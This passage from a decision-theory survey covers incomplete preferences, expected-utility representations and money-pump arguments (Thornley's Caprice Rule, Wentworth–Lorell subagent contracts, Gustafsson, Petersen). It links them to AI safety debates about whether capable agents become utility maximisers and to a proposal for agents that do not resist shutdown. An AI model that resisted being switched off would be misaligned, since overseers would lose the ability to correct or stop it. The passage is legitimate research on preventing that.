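The sizes of the numbers now matter, as well as their order. Under f, a coin toss between A+ and B has an expected value of 2, the same as A. Squaring the values of f leaves the three jobs in the same order but gives the toss an expected value of 5 and A a value of 4. Replacing f with its square would therefore change which lotteries the person prefers to A.

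Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok asked whether a weaker continuity condition would be enough. One candidate, *mixture continuity*, says that if every mixture of x and y is strictly better than z, however small the share of x, then y is at least as good as z. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, show that every preference that can be represented by expected utilities satisfies this condition. When there are finitely many prizes, mixture continuity and independence also guarantee such a representation. But in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's setting with infinitely many prizes, some preferences satisfy both conditions without having one. The 2021 paper leaves open whether a condition stronger than mixture continuity but weaker than the original would be enough.

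Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, raises a more basic objection, which concerns independence itself. He imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The consumer has no preference between the status quo and either of two trades: gaining four apples while losing two oranges, or gaining four oranges while losing two apples. A coin toss between these trades brings an expected gain of one apple and one orange. If one utility function counts apples and the other counts oranges, the toss has higher expected utility than the status quo on both, so the consumer should strictly prefer it. Yet neither possible outcome of the toss is preferred to the status quo. This violates Lederman's principle of *Negative Dominance*, under which a lottery can be strictly better than another only if one of its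 possible outcomes is strictly better than one of the other's.

Lederman proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich set of outcomes, and develops a consistent theory that gives up independence. A defender of independence can reply that the toss is better on every way of weighing apples against oranges, while each outcome is worse on some. Negative Dominance holds in every plausible theory of complete preferences, which partly explains why it looks compelling but doesn't establish it for incomplete preferences.

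### Strict preferences between lotteries

Even when f and g each preserve every strict preference between jobs, one of them can fail to preserve a strict preference between lotteries. Under f, a toss between A+ and B has the same expected value as A. Under g, the toss has an expected value of 2.5 and A has a value of 1. The person therefore strictly prefers the toss to A, but someone who maximised f alone might choose A.

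Evren shows that this problem is general. If a compact set of functions represents preferences in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's sense, and every function in it preserves every strict preference, then the preferences are either complete or contain no strict preferences. Suppose the set is finite. Then p is strictly better than q exactly when every function gives p a higher value, so a small enough change to either lottery preserves the strict preference. Weak preferences are also preserved in limits. David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that if preferences on a connected space have both properties, and include at least one strict preference, they must be complete. Alcantud and colleagues use the same theorem to show that, on any connected space, finitely many continuous Richter–Peleg utilities can't represent incomplete preferences that include a strict preference.

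Larger sets can avoid the problem. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) explain in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* that, with finitely many prizes, one can replace each function u with all the functions u + εu\*, where u\* is a single function of Aumann's kind and ε is any positive number. Each of these functions keeps every strict preference, and together they represent the same relation. But the set isn't compact, because it includes functions arbitrarily close to u without necessarily including u.

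Evren instead changes the rule. A compact set of functions still represents the preferences, but p is strictly better than q only when its value is strictly higher under every function, and the two are indifferent only when their values are equal under every function. If the representing set is also convex, the unbeaten lotteries in any convex set of lotteries are exactly those that maximise some function in the representing set. But under this rule the toss between A+ and B is unranked against A, even though the toss is better under g and no worse under f. Evren accepts this as a normative disadvantage and defends the representation mainly as an analytical tool.

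### Several people and uncertain beliefs

When several people have gaps in their preferences, a group has to combine their sets of utility functions. Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon showed in 2015 that if the group follows the Pareto principle, ranking p at least as high as q whenever everyone does, then each of its utility functions must be a weighted sum of functions taken one from each person's set, plus a constant. But the group may discard some combinations. Suppose both members of a couple have the preferences given by f and g, and are choosing a job for one of them. Under the Pareto principle, the couple may use f alone and rank A above B, though neither partner does.

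Kurata and Nakamura rule this out by adding the principle that if nobody finds p at least as good as q, neither does the group. Suppose everyone's functions agree on the strict ranking of at least one pair of prizes. They prove that the principle then holds exactly when, for every choice of one function from each person, some weighted sum of the chosen functions is among the group's functions. If everyone has the same set, the two principles together require the group to have that set too, up to changes of scale. The couple must then leave A and B unranked.

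In all these models the probabilities are given, so the gaps come from unsettled tastes. Gaps can also come from unsettled beliefs. Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) allows for both by building on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a person ranks propositions such as "I take the laboratory job". Bradley's representation theorem uses a set of pairs, each with a probability function P and a desirability function V. One proposition is at least as good as another exactly when its desirability is at least as high in every pair. Within each pair, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities under P.

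Suppose the laboratory job, B, is worth 4 if the laboratory keeps its funding and 0 if it doesn't, while A is worth 2 and A+ is worth 2.1. If the chance of funding ranges from 40% to 60% across the pairs, the expected value of B ranges from 1.6 to 2.4. B is then unranked against both teaching offers, although the person has no doubt about how much each outcome is worth.

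## Whether agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited

Researchers in AI safety have often argued that a capable agent must act as if it maximised the expected value of a single utility function, or else do worse by its own preferences. An agent with gaps in its preferences has no such function, so on this view it will either do worse or fill the gaps. The usual evidence is a *money pump*, a sequence of offers that leads an agent to a *dominated* result, which is one worse by its own preferences than something it could have had.

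In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that none of the theorems usually cited to show that agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, takes completeness as an axiom and is not about exploitation. The case against incomplete preferences therefore depends on particular money pumps and on assumptions about how an agent chooses between options it doesn't rank.

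### A committee with vetoes

In a 2019 essay, *Why Subagents?*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that incomplete preferences need not make an agent waste resources, because only cyclic preferences do that. For example, an agent might keep mushroom pizza when it has mushroom and keep anchovy when it has anchovy. It isn't indifferent, since it refuses to swap in either direction, but nobody can get it to trade one for the other and back again. Wentworth also argued that a committee can represent any acyclic preferences if each member has a utility function and vetoes any trade that lowers it.

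The smallest committee has as many members as the order dimension of the preferences, so the argument relies on the finite case of the intersection theorem. Wentworth's main example was a financial market, whose traders accept only trades that suit them. The market's behaviour depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, which changes as they trade. In general, no single utility function describes such a market, even though markets are the standard example of something hard to exploit.

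### Two sequences of offers

Under the *veto rule*, a person accepts a trade only if no utility function in the representing set gives the new option a lower value. For the job offers, f gives A+, A and B the values 3, 2 and 1, and g gives them 2, 1 and 3. Suppose a recruiter can swap one job for another, and the person knows all the offers in advance.

In the *souring* sequence, the person starts with A+. The recruiter offers B for it and, if the person accepts, then offers A for B. Accepting both swaps would leave the person with A instead of A+. But the first swap lowers f from 3 to 1, so someone who follows the veto rule refuses it and keeps A+.

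In the *sweetening* sequence, the person holds A. The recruiter offers B for it and then, if the person accepts, offers A+ for B. The first swap lowers f from 2 to 1, so the person refuses again and keeps A. This time the result is dominated, because accepting both swaps would have led to A+, which both functions rank above A.

Thornley proposed instead never choosing an option strictly worse than one you have already turned down. In the souring sequence, someone who accepts B has turned down A+, so the policy rules out then accepting A. Remembering past options is enough to avoid a loss here, but not in the sweetening sequence. Someone who refuses B there keeps A without having turned down A+, because the recruiter offers A+ only to people who hold B. To avoid the loss, they must look ahead and see that accepting B would lead to an offer of A+.

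Thornley later stated the *Caprice Rule*, which covers both cases. It forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in an outcome that scores at least as high on every utility function and higher on at least one. The agent may choose freely among the remaining sequences.

| Rule | Possible results, souring sequence | Possible results, sweetening sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | A+ | A |
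| Free choice between unranked jobs | A+, B or A | A, B or A+ |
| Thornley's policy, with memory only | A+ or B | A, B or A+ |
| Caprice Rule | A+ or B | B or A+ |

Thornley also argued that the policy never makes an agent with foresight choose against its preferences. Suppose the agent gave up X and now faces a choice between Y and Z, and the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. Choosing Z would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, and an agent with foresight would not have given up X for a choice between two worse options.

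### Gustafsson's case for completeness

The philosopher Gustafsson (2022) makes the most careful argument on the other side in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where he holds that rationality requires complete preferences. He concedes that the souring sequence is a poor way to exploit someone, because the person's preferences allow the bad choices but don't compel them, and the recruiter may only end up swapping B for A+. He therefore constructs a sequence that forces the loss.

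The construction relies on *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that only the options still within reach matter to a choice. Someone who holds B and could swap it for A has no reason to refuse merely because A+ was once available, since it no longer is. Gustafsson concludes that the mistake in the souring sequence is giving up A+, because that step risks ending with A and can't lead to anything better than A+. He argues that a rational person keeps A+ as a precaution, even when certain of refusing A later.

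Now add A−, which is slightly worse than A, and B−, which is slightly worse than B, and suppose that every teaching job is still unranked against every laboratory job. The person holds A+ and gets up to four offers in turn: A, A−, B and B−. Accepting any of them ends the sequence, and refusing them all means keeping A+. The person reasons backwards:

- At the last offer, B− and A+ are unranked, so the person might choose either.
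- At the offer of B, refusing could lead to B−, which is worse than B, or to A+, which is not better than B. Precaution requires accepting B.
- At the offer of A−, the choice is in effect between A− and B. These are unranked, so the person might choose either.
- At the offer of A, refusing could lead to A−, which is worse than A, or to B, which is not better than A. Precaution requires accepting A.

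The person therefore swaps A+ for A at the first step, although refusing everything would have kept A+.

Gustafsson acknowledges that this argument would fail if people were required to stick to a plan unless they preferred to abandon it. He rejects this requirement because the reasons for a plan can lapse. Someone who has refused B can no longer get it, so it is hard to see why B's having been better should still count against B−.

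This is a serious objection to the claim that rationality requires Thornley's policy. But Thornley's opponents in AI safety are predicting what capable agents will do, so the only relevant question is whether an agent can follow such a policy and foresee that it will. An agent that plans to refuse all four offers, and does so, keeps A+. Gustafsson's argument would show at most that the agent could have abandoned the plan without being irrational.

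In an exchange in the book, Wlodek Rabinowicz models a gap as indecision between two complete orderings. For the jobs, one ordering ranks B above A+ above A, and the other ranks A+ above A above B. Each swap in the souring sequence is an improvement according to one ordering, but the two swaps together make things worse according to both. Rabinowicz takes this to show that a sequence of choices can be irrational even when no single choice in it is. Gustafsson replies that a verdict on the whole sequence doesn't guide the agent at any particular moment. One answer is the Caprice Rule, under which the agent chooses between whole sequences from the start.

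### Contracts between committee members

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdrew the 2019 conclusion. Wentworth credits the change of mind to Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher. In the essay's example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
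| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Pepperoni is A+, mushroom is A, and anchovy is B. John's numbers are f, and David's are g. John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract giving up these two vetoes.

Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and get one offer, which is pepperoni three times out of four and anchovy otherwise. If both simply give up their vetoes, they lose anchovy too often for David's liking. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. If David gives up his veto with probability 1/3, the chance of anchovy stays the same and the only change is from mushroom to pepperoni:

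| Arrangement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1.875 | 2.375 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 |

Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever preferences have the pattern of A+, A and B, which they call *strong incompleteness*. Without that pattern, a single utility function describes the agent if one treats any remaining unranked options as tied. They conclude that agents with strongly incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, and that only utility maximisers are stable.

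Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, and they identify several weak points. It requires John and David to hold the same beliefs about which offers will come, and to be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination is realistic when something such as a designer, evolution or a training process shapes the agent's preferences in advance.

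### How much the agent can foresee

Thornley replied that the contract improves only on the short-sighted veto rule. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule already accepts B on the way from A to A+, so it has nothing to gain from the contract. An agent that can't see the later offer may end with A, but because it can't see that offer, it has no motive to change its preferences.

Thornley argued that completing a short-sighted agent's preferences may not help even if its designer is far-sighted. Suppose that in half of cases choosing B over A leads to an offer of A+, and in the other half choosing A over B leads to an offer of B+, an improved version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of a dominated result is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the A+ case comes up 60% of the time, the designer can cut the risk to 40% by making the agent always choose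 B. To cut it further, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can use the Caprice Rule.

Wentworth answered that small decision trees with known offers are a poor model of the world, where the real difficulty is knowing which trades will be available. Thornley responded by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose that accepting B gives the person a 20% chance of ending with A+ and otherwise leaves them with B. Under f, accepting has an expected value of 1.4, and A has a value of 2. Under g, the values are 2.8 and 1. Because the two rankings disagree, the lottery is unranked against A, so someone who keeps A has not chosen anything worse. Once the chance of A+ reaches 50%, f no longer ranks the lottery below A, and the Caprice Rule requires the person to accept.

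A commenter objected that keeping A is a mistake even at 20%, because accepting B never leads to anything worse than A and sometimes leads to something better. Thornley showed that this principle produces a cycle. Consider four options that depend on one coin toss:

1. B, however the coin lands
2. B− on heads and A+ on tails
3. A, however the coin lands
4. A− on heads and B+ on tails

Each option is strictly better than the next on one side of the coin and unranked against it on the other, and the fourth is related to the first in the same way. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore prefer each option to the next and the last to the first. Such a cycle is a much clearer fault than a gap in preferences.

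### Petersen's choice rule

Petersen (2023) proved formal versions of this reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, the agent first discards every plan that is strictly worse than another available plan, and every plan tied with a discarded one. It may then follow any remaining plan that was not strictly worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage. The second step only chooses among plans that the first step leaves, so the agent never has to choose against a preference.

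Petersen proves that an agent with this rule never follows a dominated plan when it knows what each choice leads to. The agent's preferences need only be Suzumura consistent. The result extends to uncertainty if those preferences stay stable and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For agents that predict their own later choices, the result holds without the probability condition. The proofs allow many utility functions but only one probability function, so they cover incompleteness that comes from unsettled tastes but not from unsettled beliefs.

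These theorems don't rule out Wentworth's suggestion that the Caprice Rule merely completes an agent's preferences slowly, adding a new one each time the agent has to choose. Petersen calls this *trammelling* and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows its decision tree, or at least has beliefs about it. For example, if a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. But both plans were open to the mule at the start, and its later steps only carry out the one it picked.

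Unforeseen offers are harder to handle. Suppose the person gives up A+ for B, expecting no further offers, and the recruiter then offers A. The person must keep B to avoid a dominated result. To that extent, the person chooses as if B ranked above A, although the two are unranked. Petersen proves a limit on this effect when the options divide into groups, with each option ranked against every other option in its own group and none outside it. The agent may then still choose at least one option from each group, however the decision tree grows. For the jobs, these are A+ and B. The limit doesn't cover the full pizza menu in Wentworth and Lorell's own example, which doesn't divide this way. Sausage ranks above both mushroom and anchovy, but those two are unranked against each other.

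### What the agent's choices reveal

Wentworth objected that Petersen had defined the problem away. He argued that an agent with Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan, so the completion happens all at once instead of gradually. In his view, what matters in practice is the preferences the agent's behaviour reveals, not which plans it could have picked.

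Whether agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited matters in practice for a proposal to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. Thornley develops it in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (September 2025). Such an agent has preferences only between histories of the same length, so it has none about when it is shut down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained reinforcement-learning agents in simple grid worlds to behave this way.

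Petersen replied that a single choice reveals very little. Someone who picks B from A+, A and B today may pick A+ tomorrow. An observer could describe this person as indifferent between A+ and B, but would then wrongly predict that they always choose B+ over A+.

The usual ways of inferring preferences from choices assume that preferences are complete, so they can't detect gaps. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes this point about revealed preference theory in economics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data used to align AI systems with human values on similar grounds, because people comparing two answers generally have to pick one and can't say that neither is better.

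Wentworth and Petersen agreed on a better test. An agent reveals a gap if it pays to move from A to A+ but never pays to move between a teaching job and the laboratory job, in either direction, even after small improvements to one of them. They did not settle whether a capable agent with Petersen's rule would keep passing this test when it has many opportunities to trade. Petersen thought the results on trammelling gave reason for optimism, and Wentworth called the question his main crux. The argument has continued since, and a May 2026 post titled *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* links to Petersen's results.

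### Which committee represents the agent

Wentworth and Petersen also disagreed about which subagents the committee must include. Wentworth described an agent with a gap as two subagents. Petersen, relying on Bradley's representation theorem, replied that the committee must include a subagent for every coherent way of completing the preferences, and listed five for a case with the same structure as A+, A and B. These are the five ordering extensions of the job example. Wentworth called the full set "overkill" because the committee only has to reproduce the original preferences.

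Wentworth is right about the ranking of the three jobs, since two of the five orderings are enough. Petersen accepted that the full set isn't always necessary for preferences of this kind. But contracts depend on more than a ranking. If David valued anchovy at 2.1 instead of 3, his ordering of the toppings would be the same, but giving up both vetoes outright would raise his expected utility from 1.925 to 2.025, so he would accept a deal that he rejects with the original numbers. The intersection theorem supplies only orderings, so it doesn't determine which of these numbers to use.

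The randomised contract depends less on them. It moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni and leaves anchovy alone, so it is an improvement for anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom. To balance it, John and David still need probabilities for the offers, and they need a way to hold each other to the agreement. Thornley and Petersen instead add a rule for choosing between plans, and give the agent enough memory and foresight to apply it. Neither set of additions follows from the preferences. A committee that uses its vetoes and an agent that follows the Caprice Rule can rank A+, A and B in the same way, and so have the same representing sets of orderings. In the sweetening sequence, however, the committee keeps A and the agent never does.
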